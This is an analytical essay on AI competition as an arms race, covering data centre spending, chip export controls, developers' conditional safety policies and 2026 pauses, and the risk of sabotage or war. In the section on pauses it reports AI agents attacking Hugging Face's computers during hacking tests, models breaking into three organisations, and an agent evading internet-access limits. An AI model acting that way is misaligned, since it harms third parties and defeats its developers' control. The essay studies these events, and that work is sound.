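The last explanation is that companies are buying scarce chips, land and power before someone else does. This resembles arming, because one company's purchase leaves less for the others. But this kind of buying should stop once supplies catch up, while an arms race would continue. Shortages do affect total spending. Microsoft cut its spending forecast for 2026 by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

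| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | Data that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching rivals | A company builds less when a rival is forced to slow down | Internal investment papers; changes in plans after a rival's delays |
| Ordinary demand | New capacity fills quickly and rental prices hold up | Use of installed chips; prices per hour of compute |
| Expected profit | Companies would build nearly as much without a rival | Internal forecasts of the return on extra capacity |
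| Speculation | Building falls when credit becomes expensive | Borrowing costs; cancelled orders |
| Pre-empting scarce supplies | Companies buy long before they can use what they buy, then stop when supplies are plentiful | Unused chips and power contracts; resales |

A setback at one company would be the most useful test of whether its rivals are building to meet demand or only to keep up. If a court order or a power shortage delayed the company's data centres, its customers would look elsewhere, and a competitor building to meet demand would build more, while one that was only trying to keep up could safely build less. Microsoft's delays in October were too small to serve as a test, since they came to less than 1% of the four companies' planned spending.

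### A range for the waste

Nobody has measured how much of the spending exists only because of rivals. If the share is between 10% and 50%, then $73 billion to $363 billion of the $725 billion planned for 2026 would be an attempt to keep pace with competitors. The 10% to 50% range is an assumption, chosen to be wide, and the evidence above doesn't rule out a share outside it.

| Share that only matches rivals (assumed) | Amount in 2026 | Share of US GDP | Share of world GDP | Compared with world military spending in 2025 |
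|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $73bn | 0.2% | 0.06% | 2.5% |
| 25% | $181bn | 0.6% | 0.16% | 6% |
| 50% | $363bn | 1.2% | 0.3% | 13% |

The highest figure is slightly more than China's military budget, which SIPRI estimates at about $340 billion, but well under half of what the United States spends on its armed forces. Companies are therefore not yet wasting as much on an AI race as states spend on arms. Total spending on the data centres, useful or not, is also still smaller than the American military budget, but it will exceed that budget if it rises to over $1.1 trillion in 2027, as Bank of America thinks possible.

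The table probably overstates the loss, because it treats compute bought to match a rival as earning nothing. In the earlier example where compute earned revenue, about 57% of a company's spending was due to its rival, but its lost profit was only 12% of its total spending. The same proportions applied to the plans for 2026 would mean $413 billion of spending due to rivals and a loss of about $85 billion.

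Customers may also gain from compute that companies regret buying. Too many data centres would make AI services cheaper, much as the overbuilding of fibre-optic cables in the late 1990s made later internet traffic cheaper. Missiles built by two rivals don't benefit others in this way. The gain from excess compute may be shorter-lived, though, because much of the money spent on AI goes into servers with a useful life of about six years, while a cable can still work after lying unused for ten.

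Including other omitted costs would raise the estimate. It covers only four companies, leaving out SpaceX, Oracle and every Chinese company. It also counts only money. If racing leads developers to skip safety work, the expected damage from an accident could be much larger than anything in the table.

### Governments that build because a rival is building

Governments are more open than companies about citing rivalry as their reason for building. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes a race for global dominance in AI and compares it with the space race. Its infrastructure section justifies building by pointing to what a rival already has, stating that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its electricity grid.

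In May 2024 China also set up the third stage of a national fund for its chip industry, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), after the United States had restricted its access to advanced chips. China already aimed to replace foreign chips before those restrictions, so they cannot be the only reason for the fund.

Governments have so far done more to speed up private data centre construction than to pay for it. The American plan relies mainly on faster permits and easier access to land and power. A government that wanted data centres for military reasons might therefore add little to its own budget, and its arming would show up as spending by private companies. Military budgets would then understate how much the two countries are competing.

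### Export controls and the withholding of technology

A state that wants to preserve its lead can slow its rival's building as well as speed up its own. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022. A few weeks earlier, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough in some technologies, and that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible. The concern is the gap between the two countries' stocks, as in the arms-race models.

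Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2022), in *Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion*, examine why a technologically leading country would refuse to share its technology, and give American restrictions on China as an example. In their guns-versus-butter model, some of each country's butter is open to seizure, and the two countries divide that part in proportion to their guns. Before the countries arm, the leader decides whether to offer its technology and the laggard decides whether to accept it.

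A general-purpose technology makes a country better at producing both guns and butter. The table is for a case where all the butter can be seized and the leader can produce 1 unit of either. A full transfer, shown in the last row, raises the laggard to the same level.

| What the laggard can produce | Leader's guns | Laggard's guns | Leader ends with | Laggard ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
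| 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A laggard that can produce less than a third as much as the leader puts everything it has into guns. Better technology then makes it a stronger opponent without adding any butter to share. Above a third, the laggard also produces butter, and the leader gains from each improvement. A leader that would end with 0.64 without the transfer will therefore refuse it, while one that would end with 0.40 will offer it. The leader is indifferent when the laggard can produce 0.125 as much as it can, because it gets 0.50 with or without the transfer. If half of each country's butter were safe from seizure, the leader would refuse only when the laggard could produce less than about 0.05 as much.

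Refusing to transfer the technology is itself wasteful. In the first row, the two countries end with a combined 0.82 if the leader refuses and 1.00 if it agrees. The laggard would gain 0.32 from the technology and the leader would lose 0.14, so the laggard could compensate the leader if it could commit not to turn the technology into guns. The output lost to export controls is thus also a cost of anarchy.

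The basic model fits American policy badly, because it implies that the United States would do better to share technology with China. China is not far behind in productivity and is far from putting everything into guns, since it spends about 1.7% of its GDP on its military. Camacho and colleagues find two conditions under which the United States would do better not to share. The first is that the production of butter also depends on a fixed input, such as land. Extra technology is then less useful for butter, and the laggard puts more of it into guns. If this effect is strong enough, the leader loses from any improvement in the laggard's technology, however close the two countries are. The second condition is that the technology improves only guns, in which case the leader always loses.

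Technology that improves only butter has the opposite effect. The laggard shifts resources away from guns, and the leader never loses by sharing it. The case for the United States selling a chip therefore depends on whether the buyer uses it for military or civilian purposes. American policy has instead been based on the chip's quality. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not Nvidia's best, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

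The model has only one period, so it leaves out the strongest objection to export controls, which is that a laggard that cannot buy technology may develop its own. China's chip fund suggests that this is happening to some extent, and the controls may give the United States a larger lead now but make China more independent later. They also reduce American chipmakers' sales, which help pay for their next designs.

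American chip controls forbid direct sales of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies but, according to LaC News24, do not stop those companies from using the same chips remotely. Rented compute is less useful than owned compute in a confrontation because the owner can switch it off, which makes it a poor basis for a breakout that takes months. But a company can keep a model it has already trained on rented chips, even if it loses access to them.

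Export controls are a milder response to a rival's rise than the attacks on nuclear programmes described earlier. They may even reduce the danger of war by slowing the shift in power, which in Powell's model leaves more time for a deal. The oil embargo that preceded Pearl Harbor suggests that such restrictions can also provoke an attack. But the embargo threatened a fleet that Japan already had, whereas chip controls mostly limit what China can add to its stock of chips, so they put less pressure on China to act quickly.

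## What developers' safety commitments and pauses show

Safety effort is the time, staff and computing power a developer spends on making its systems safe, even though this slows its work somewhat. Race models predict that competitors will cut this effort, but it is much harder to see from outside than the cost of a data centre, which anyone can read in its owner's quarterly report. The evidence on whether developers do cut it comes from their written policies, from complaints by staff and reviewers, and from the occasions in 2026 when a developer stopped its own work.

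### Restraint that depends on rivals

In September 2023, the AI developer Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, even if that meant pausing. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company mainly justified the change by pointing to a collective action problem, in which the risk depends on all the leading companies and a developer that slowed down alone would fall behind less careful rivals. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

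The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix on competitors, also in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), sets out when the company would delay its work. The company commits to delays only for "highly capable" models, those that could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost or double the rate of AI progress.

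If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. It does not promise to delay if a careless rival is close behind, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

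OpenAI added a condition to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before adjusting them, it said, it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, and a reviewer in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that the framework as a whole "isn't much of a commitment". Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

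| Developer | Rivals' conduct | What the developer has said it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No rival is close | Delay until the lead is no longer significant |
| Anthropic | All close rivals have strong safeguards | Delay until it matches them |
| Anthropic | A close rival has weak safeguards | No commitment |
| OpenAI | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May lower its requirements, with public notice |
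| Google DeepMind | Others do not adopt similar protocols | May not adopt them either |

Anthropic's conditions resemble the strategy that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and they depend just as much on knowing what rivals are doing. Anthropic concedes that it will often not know enough to tell which case applies.

These clauses are good evidence that the companies believe they face a commitment problem, or want others to believe it. They are weaker evidence that rivalry caused the change, since a company that wanted more freedom for other reasons could include the same clauses. GovAI reports a second justification that has little to do with rivals. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold triggered expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason to avoid the declaration.

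How much Anthropic gave up is also in dispute. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version moved away from "binding ourselves to the mast". He added that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if others did not follow. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of that post replied that the policy had read as an unconditional promise, and that making it conditional was a massive change. Both can be right. The policy was never a firm commitment, because Anthropic could rewrite it, but outsiders may still have relied on it.

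The gap between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it promises to do on its own gives a rough idea of how much rivalry reduces safety. For AI that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that every developer make its models secure against theft even by teams backed by leading states. On its own, it promises ambitious research projects on security, complete logs of its AI development, and regular tests of its models' behaviour. If the company is sincere, the difference is safety it would provide if rivals did the same. But it might fall short of the recommendations even without rivals, because nobody has shown how to reach that level of security at a reasonable cost.

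### Evidence of cut corners

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4 in 2023. The report came shortly before OpenAI revised its risk framework, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The newspaper's sources were unnamed, and some of them had done the testing. OpenAI had moved towards automated tests, which take less time, so the shorter periods do not prove that it tested less.

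In a 2024 review still posted on its policy page, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. It judged the added risk to be minimal. The company then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed work. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic met a goal for finding weaknesses in its safeguards against biological weapons in October 2026, almost three months early, though it had set both the goal and the test itself.

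Late documents are easier to check because their dates are public. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report weeks later, although it had promised in Seoul the year before to be open about such assessments. Elon Musk's xAI set itself a deadline of May 2025 for its final safety framework and published it in August. These delays show that the companies put product releases ahead of paperwork, but not how much testing they did before release.

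In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control future, much more capable AI. It dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Leike had inside knowledge of the company, but he had also lost an argument there about resources, which may have influenced his account.

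The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the most widely cited independent rating. The December 2025 edition gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies grades in the D range. The companies with the weakest models mostly had the worst grades. This could be because laggards cut corners to catch up, but leading companies also face more scrutiny and have more money for safety staff. The institute is not a neutral judge. Techkoll's Swedish report *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) links to a statement in which the institute condemned Anthropic for a "reckless race" towards AI that improves itself.

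None of this evidence shows what developers would have done without rivals, such as how long OpenAI would have tested its models if Google and Anthropic did not exist. Companies without close rivals also ship products early, because they need revenue or underestimate the risks. It would be more informative to compare how long the same developer tested its models when a rival was about to release one and when no rival was. Developers have the records to do this but have not published them.

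### Stopping work in the middle of a race

Two of the leading developers stopped in 2026, although in a pure race a developer with close rivals should not. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests.

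| When (2026) | Developer | What it held back | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training for two weeks; its largest planned training run until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack |
| August | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking skills; riskier training tasks, for several weeks | The three break-ins |
| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and use with tools of its most capable models | An agent evaded limits on internet access |
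| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks; general release of new frontier models | No incident, according to Anthropic |

The companies announced most of the pauses themselves, OpenAI in posts including *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Wall Street Journal was the first to report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

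The November delay is the most interesting because it did not follow an accident. Anthropic did the opposite of what a developer cutting safety to keep up would do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved the start of pretraining from November to January (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others (Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

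Amodei called a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). If the gap is three months, six weeks is half of it. Google did not slow down to match. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a weak source that mostly collects reactions, lists four new Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November.

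The pause probably set Anthropic back by less than six weeks. Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research continued and would make up for some of the delay (UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026)). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic also released new models on 22 September and 9 November. Outsiders never saw the original schedule, and they cannot tell when Anthropic will have done enough because the company decides that itself. Tech Trenches still accepts that the delay happened, because Anthropic had described it in the prospectus for its stock market listing in October, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Securities law therefore provided some of the verification that a voluntary pledge lacks.

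### What made them stop

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down because of shared risk. He gives two reasons, that AI has been speeding up AI development since the summer and that a more capable swarm like the one at Hugging Face could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. As in race models with many competitors, Anthropic's delay can remove only part of the danger. Amodei thinks the delay also influences other companies, because they copy practices that attract staff and customers.

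Liability is a more ordinary explanation. A developer whose agents break into another company's computers can expect lawsuits and investigations, and it bears those costs alone. That would explain OpenAI's pauses even if the company had no concern for the industry as a whole. It explains the November delay less well, since nothing had gone wrong.

Developers also have commercial reasons for caution. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files needs the agent to stay within its instructions, so shelving GPT-6.1 Astra could have been an ordinary decision about a faulty product. Anthropic spent part of the delay protecting its models against theft, which keeps them from competitors as well as dangerous users.

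Investors do not seem to have objected to the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning it became news. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so Tech Trenches does not attribute the whole rise to the announcement. If shareholders don't mind caution, or even like it, a developer can slow down without sacrificing much, and its decision to do so is weak evidence of what it would give up under pressure.

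Shared risk is the best explanation for a pause when no incident preceded it, customers would not have noticed the problem, and rivals kept going. The November delay comes closest to meeting these conditions, but it also helped protect trade secrets, so some doubt remains about the motive. Extending it beyond January while Google kept releasing models would be stronger evidence.

A company can also restrain itself in one area while racing in another. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, recounts an exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed signs that Anthropic was racing, including $500 billion of deals for computing power, a team designing its own chips, heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research, and the weaker scaling policy. Amodei replied with a list that included supporting a California safety law, strictly filtering biology questions, holding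 back a model called Mythos, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Anthropic lost revenue or time through several of these measures, but none of them reduced the amount of compute it was buying.

Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable ones, with safety research exempt. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long. The difference suggests how much longer Anthropic would wait if its rivals had to wait too. But a large company could also favour a long wait because smaller competitors would find the rules harder to bear, as Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argued in a response that Freedom Bunker quotes.

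### Promises that rivals can check

A promise can solve a commitment problem if others can tell when someone breaks it and whoever breaks it ends up worse off. The September essay links to a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which shares its name with the plan. An open letter like this lets people state a preference publicly, but it gives nobody the means to check on the companies or punish them.

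Amodei's plan begins by giving evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek similar limits with authoritarian states. He called the evaluators the key to verifying any agreement and committed Anthropic to admitting them at once. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day that "we will do the same" (Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026)). Elon Musk replied that Amodei was right. Neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan (Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*). Altman's pledge is an example of matching applied to restraint, since one company's public step made it easier for its rival to take the same one.

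In October, Anthropic gave access to six employees of METR, an outside evaluator. They have company laptops and office space and can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, apart from customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR will publish its results. Anthropic cannot veto publication but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Reuters had earlier reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

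These arrangements are limited, partly because the companies choose their own evaluators. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people cannot audit a company of Anthropic's size and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wrote in December that developers were not providing the full access they had promised because they had intellectual property to hide. Arms control involves a similar conflict between inspection and secrecy, though here the secrets are commercial.

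The evaluators can confirm that a company follows its own rules, such as the 14-day wait, but they can verify little about rivals that have not given them access. For rivals to match each other's pace, METR or a similar evaluator would need comparable access at every leading developer and would have to report each one's progress, which is what the companies most want to keep secret.

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators (the six are listed in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). The accord is voluntary, and no court could enforce it. A company that broke it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the government's displeasure, which matters to companies that need permits and federal contracts. The accord also does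 not limit how fast companies may develop AI, so a signatory could keep every pledge and still race.

The United States and China announced in September that they would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November. The channel would reduce the risk of war through misunderstanding. If an AI system attacked Chinese networks by accident, for example, American officials could explain what had happened before China retaliated. But the channel does not stop either government from building AI faster, so the commitment problem remains.

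By the end of November, Amodei had turned to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to control the pace of development. Mathur reports that the proposal would let regulators block the training as well as the release of a dangerous model. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may become. Neither proposal was law at the start of December.

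| Arrangement | What it restrains | Who can check | Who can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' own policies | Training and release, under conditions | Mostly the company; some outside reviewers | The company's board |
| Embedded evaluators | Departures from stated practice | METR, at Anthropic | Nobody; METR can publish |
| White House accord | Nothing directly; requires outside evaluation | Evaluators the companies choose | Nobody |
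| US–China dialogue | Nothing so far | Each government | Nobody |
| Amodei's proposed law | Release, training and the use of AI in AI research | Licensed auditors and agencies | American regulators and courts |

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can fine those that do not. OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a document for these duties, separate from their voluntary policies. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. Calvin complains that Anthropic's legal document is weaker than its voluntary policy and contains nothing binding on the internal use of its models. Anthropic's voluntary policy has had nine versions since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026, which suggests why a company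 would not want a court to hold it to any one version.

An American law could hold American companies to a common pace, but it would not bind Chinese developers, so the commitment problem would move from companies to governments.

### What a lead is worth

Governments face the same choice as companies when they decide how strictly to regulate. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that many have given up safety rules in the hope of a lead that will bring them little security. He notes that AI capabilities spread quickly, and that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He also argues that removing rules speeds up innovation less than governments expect, because rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty. In his view, weaker oversight makes disinformation, biological weapons and uncontrollable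 AI more likely, and these threaten the country that deregulated as well as its rivals.

The argument implies that if a lead disappears within months and rules hardly slow a country down, a government would gain by regulating even if its rivals did not. Deregulation would then be a mistake that governments could correct without a treaty. The title suggests a commitment problem instead, in which every government would prefer rules but none can adopt them alone without losing out.

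Those who think the lead matters dispute both premises. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He also wants to use the lead to make time for safety work. He estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he wants to keep export controls on chips while slowing down at home. Mowshowitz goes further and thinks the American lead is large enough that the Chinese threat is a weak objection to slowing down.

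Suppose Congress imposed the 60- to 90-day wait after each new generation of models, each wait delayed American progress by its full length, and China did not slow down. A six-month American lead would then last two or three generations, and a 12-month lead four to six. This estimate is pessimistic, because developers could continue other work during each wait. As the lead ran out, the United States would have to let China catch up, abandon the wait, or reach an agreement.

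Abiri's figures do not show how much drawing level would matter. Two countries' chatbots can perform almost equally well even if one country has several times as much computing power to run them. If AI systems begin to do most AI research, that extra computing power could turn a lead of a few months into a much longer one. If a lead only improved a country's bargaining position, it would be worth little compared with the risk of a disaster, and Abiri's advice would be sound. But if a lead could threaten a rival's survival, a government that slowed down alone would be like a state that cuts its arms below the war constraint. In that case, Amodei's proposals would hold only if China's government accepted similar limits and let someone check them.

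## Scenarios, simulation games and surveys on whether an AI race would end in war

Instead of racing or accepting limits, a Chinese government that expected an American lead in AI to threaten its survival could try to wreck the American programme while it still had the means. An American government could do the same to a Chinese programme. Nobody has reported a government doing this over AI, so the evidence comes from strategists' arguments, role-playing games and surveys.

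### The case for expecting sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the strongest case that rivals would attack rather than fall behind. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They were partly replying to a US congressional commission that had recommended a "Manhattan Project" for advanced AI in 2024.

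They start from the claim that superintelligence would speed up all later military research. The only state with superintelligence might gain what they call subnuclear dominance, the ability to subdue rivals without disturbing their nuclear deterrents. Or it might gain a strategic monopoly, which would also upset the nuclear balance and leave rivals at its mercy. Rivals would be in danger even if the leader never meant to dominate anyone, because it might lose control of its AI.

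A threatened state could respond in stages. It would begin by spying, then use insiders or hackers to tamper with training so that the finished model performs poorly. It could then move to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then to missile strikes on data centres, which Hendrycks and his co-authors think are probably unnecessary, and finally to wider hostilities. The leading state could try to bury its data centres, but insiders and hackers could still get in. Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that building underground would take three to five times as long and push total costs to several hundred billion dollars.

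If every state expects this response, none will dare to seek a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes relations between the AI powers.

They therefore predict a standoff. The threat of sabotage works like the threat that keeps a government from starting a weapons programme in Debs and Monteiro's account. Even if a state carried out the sabotage, this would be closer to matching than to war, since the state would be paying to preserve the balance of power. A stable MAIM would therefore be a costly peace, in which each side paid for its own computing power, for guarding it, and for the means to wreck the other's. Bargaining would fail only if sabotage stopped working and one side moved on to strikes, or if the victim retaliated.

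Two parts of the proposal are also hard to reconcile. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack. But they recommend covert methods, because training runs often fail for no clear reason and the victim may not suspect sabotage. A state that blames a failed run on bad luck learns nothing about its rival's resolve and will probably try again.

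### How sure the laggard would have to be

Powell's condition assumes that the size of the power shift is known. Nobody knows whether AI will produce a decisive lead, so the lagging side also has to judge how likely that is.

In the earlier example, two states divided something worth 1 in every period, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a war cost of 0.1 each. Suppose now that they are evenly matched, and that one of them may gain a decisive lead in the next period and take everything without a fight. Otherwise nothing changes. The laggard can fight now, which is worth (0.5 − 0.1) × 10, or 4.0. If it waits, the best deal it can get is everything today, worth 1, plus up to 6.0 from the next period on if the lead never comes, because the other state could get 4.0 by fighting. After discounting, that 6.0 is worth 5.4. If *q* is the chance of a decisive lead, the laggard fights when

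4.0 > 1 + 5.4 × (1 − *q*)

which means when *q* is above 44%. The table repeats the calculation for other costs of war.

| Cost of war to each state, per period | Chance of a decisive lead above which the laggard fights |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 44% |
| 0.2 | 68% |
| 0.3 | 86% |
| 0.4 or more | Never |

In the last row, the laggard does better to enjoy what it has until its rival gains the lead than to fight, even if it is certain to lose everything afterwards. A nuclear war would be far more destructive than that row assumes, which is the main reason for doubting that AI would cause one. However, the example gives losing everything a value of zero, and a government that regarded subjugation as worse than ruin would fight in more cases.

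Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, weigh both sides. Citing a 2025 working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, an American research institute, they write that it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They add that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction, which amounts to a low *q*. An attack might also fail to eliminate the programme. On the likelihood of preventive war, *Demonstrating Restraint* places the RAND researchers at the low extreme of opinion and Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme.

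Part of the disagreement is about how large the shift could be. In a 2025 essay for a RAND collection, as Rendall and colleagues summarise it, Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, the leader could gain subnuclear dominance at most, which would improve its bargaining position but not give it a costless victory. The example above would then exaggerate the laggard's loss.

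History gives some reason to doubt that nuclear weapons rule out an attack. Rendall and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States risked nuclear war to stop a rival from improving its position. They think a similar gamble would be most likely if one side saw that the other's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. An AI race could also make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

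### Speed, visibility and the chance to catch up

Slow power shifts leave more room for a deal, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect a fast shift if AI takes over AI research completely. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into one year.

Many AI researchers think such an acceleration is possible. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts by Katja Grace and colleagues, more than half saw at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But faster research does not immediately produce weapons because, as Fearon points out in his essay, new ideas still have to pass through procurement and production. If that takes years, a state that is behind would have time to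 respond after learning of a breakthrough and before facing the resulting weapons.

It is less clear whether the laggard would learn of it. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI projects are easy to watch, since satellites can find large data centres and a single flaw in a phone or an office messaging app would let a rival spy on most companies. Rendall and colleagues reply that nobody can count AI capability as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of it are often wrong. Both claims can be true, because a rival can see the buildings long before it knows what the systems inside can do. It may then attack a harmless project on suspicion, as in Debs and Monteiro's model, or wait until it can no longer attack.

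Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI inspectors that could examine code on site and report only whether the operator was keeping to its declared limits. They call the idea speculative, but if it worked, it would ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman blame for the rarity of arms control.

The last part of the test is whether the laggard can catch up. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived, and a state that can steal its rival's best model has little need to bomb the data centre that produced it. But according to *The Manhattan Trap*, securing a superintelligence project would probably require extreme centralisation, which would make it more vulnerable to a single military attack. A leader that protected its secrets well enough would therefore remove its rival's easiest way to catch up while making an attack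 easier.

*The Manhattan Trap* also identifies a drawback of relying on matching to keep the peace. China might not attack if it thought it had a good enough chance of winning the race, but this would require a dangerously close race, with almost all AI resources devoted to speed and little room left for safety work.

### Promises from a state that expects to lead

The laggard's fear also depends on what it thinks the leader would do with its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls it "trampling" when a state uses AI to threaten another state's survival. To fear this, an adversary must believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get it, and that the United States would then trample others. If it gives each of these an 80% chance, given the ones before, the combined chance is 51%, above the example's 44% threshold for attacking. A commitment that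 reduced the last of the three chances to 60% would lower the combined chance to 38%, and the adversary would not attack.

Such a commitment would help only within a limited range. If war cost each side 0.2 per period, the threshold would be 68% and the adversary would not attack even without the commitment. In the first example, if the adversary were sure of all three things, reducing the last figure to 60% would not be enough to prevent an attack.

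Such a promise would have to bind a government that may later have different leaders and more power. The paper models a rival that cannot tell whether the leading state is restrained or aggressive. Spending money in advance to show good intentions does not help, because an aggressive state gains more from being left alone than a restrained one and would willingly spend the same amount. In the basic model, a penalty for breaking the promise works only if it is at least as large as an aggressive state's gain from domination. Reputation is unlikely to supply a penalty that large, because voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments could not punish a state they could no longer resist.

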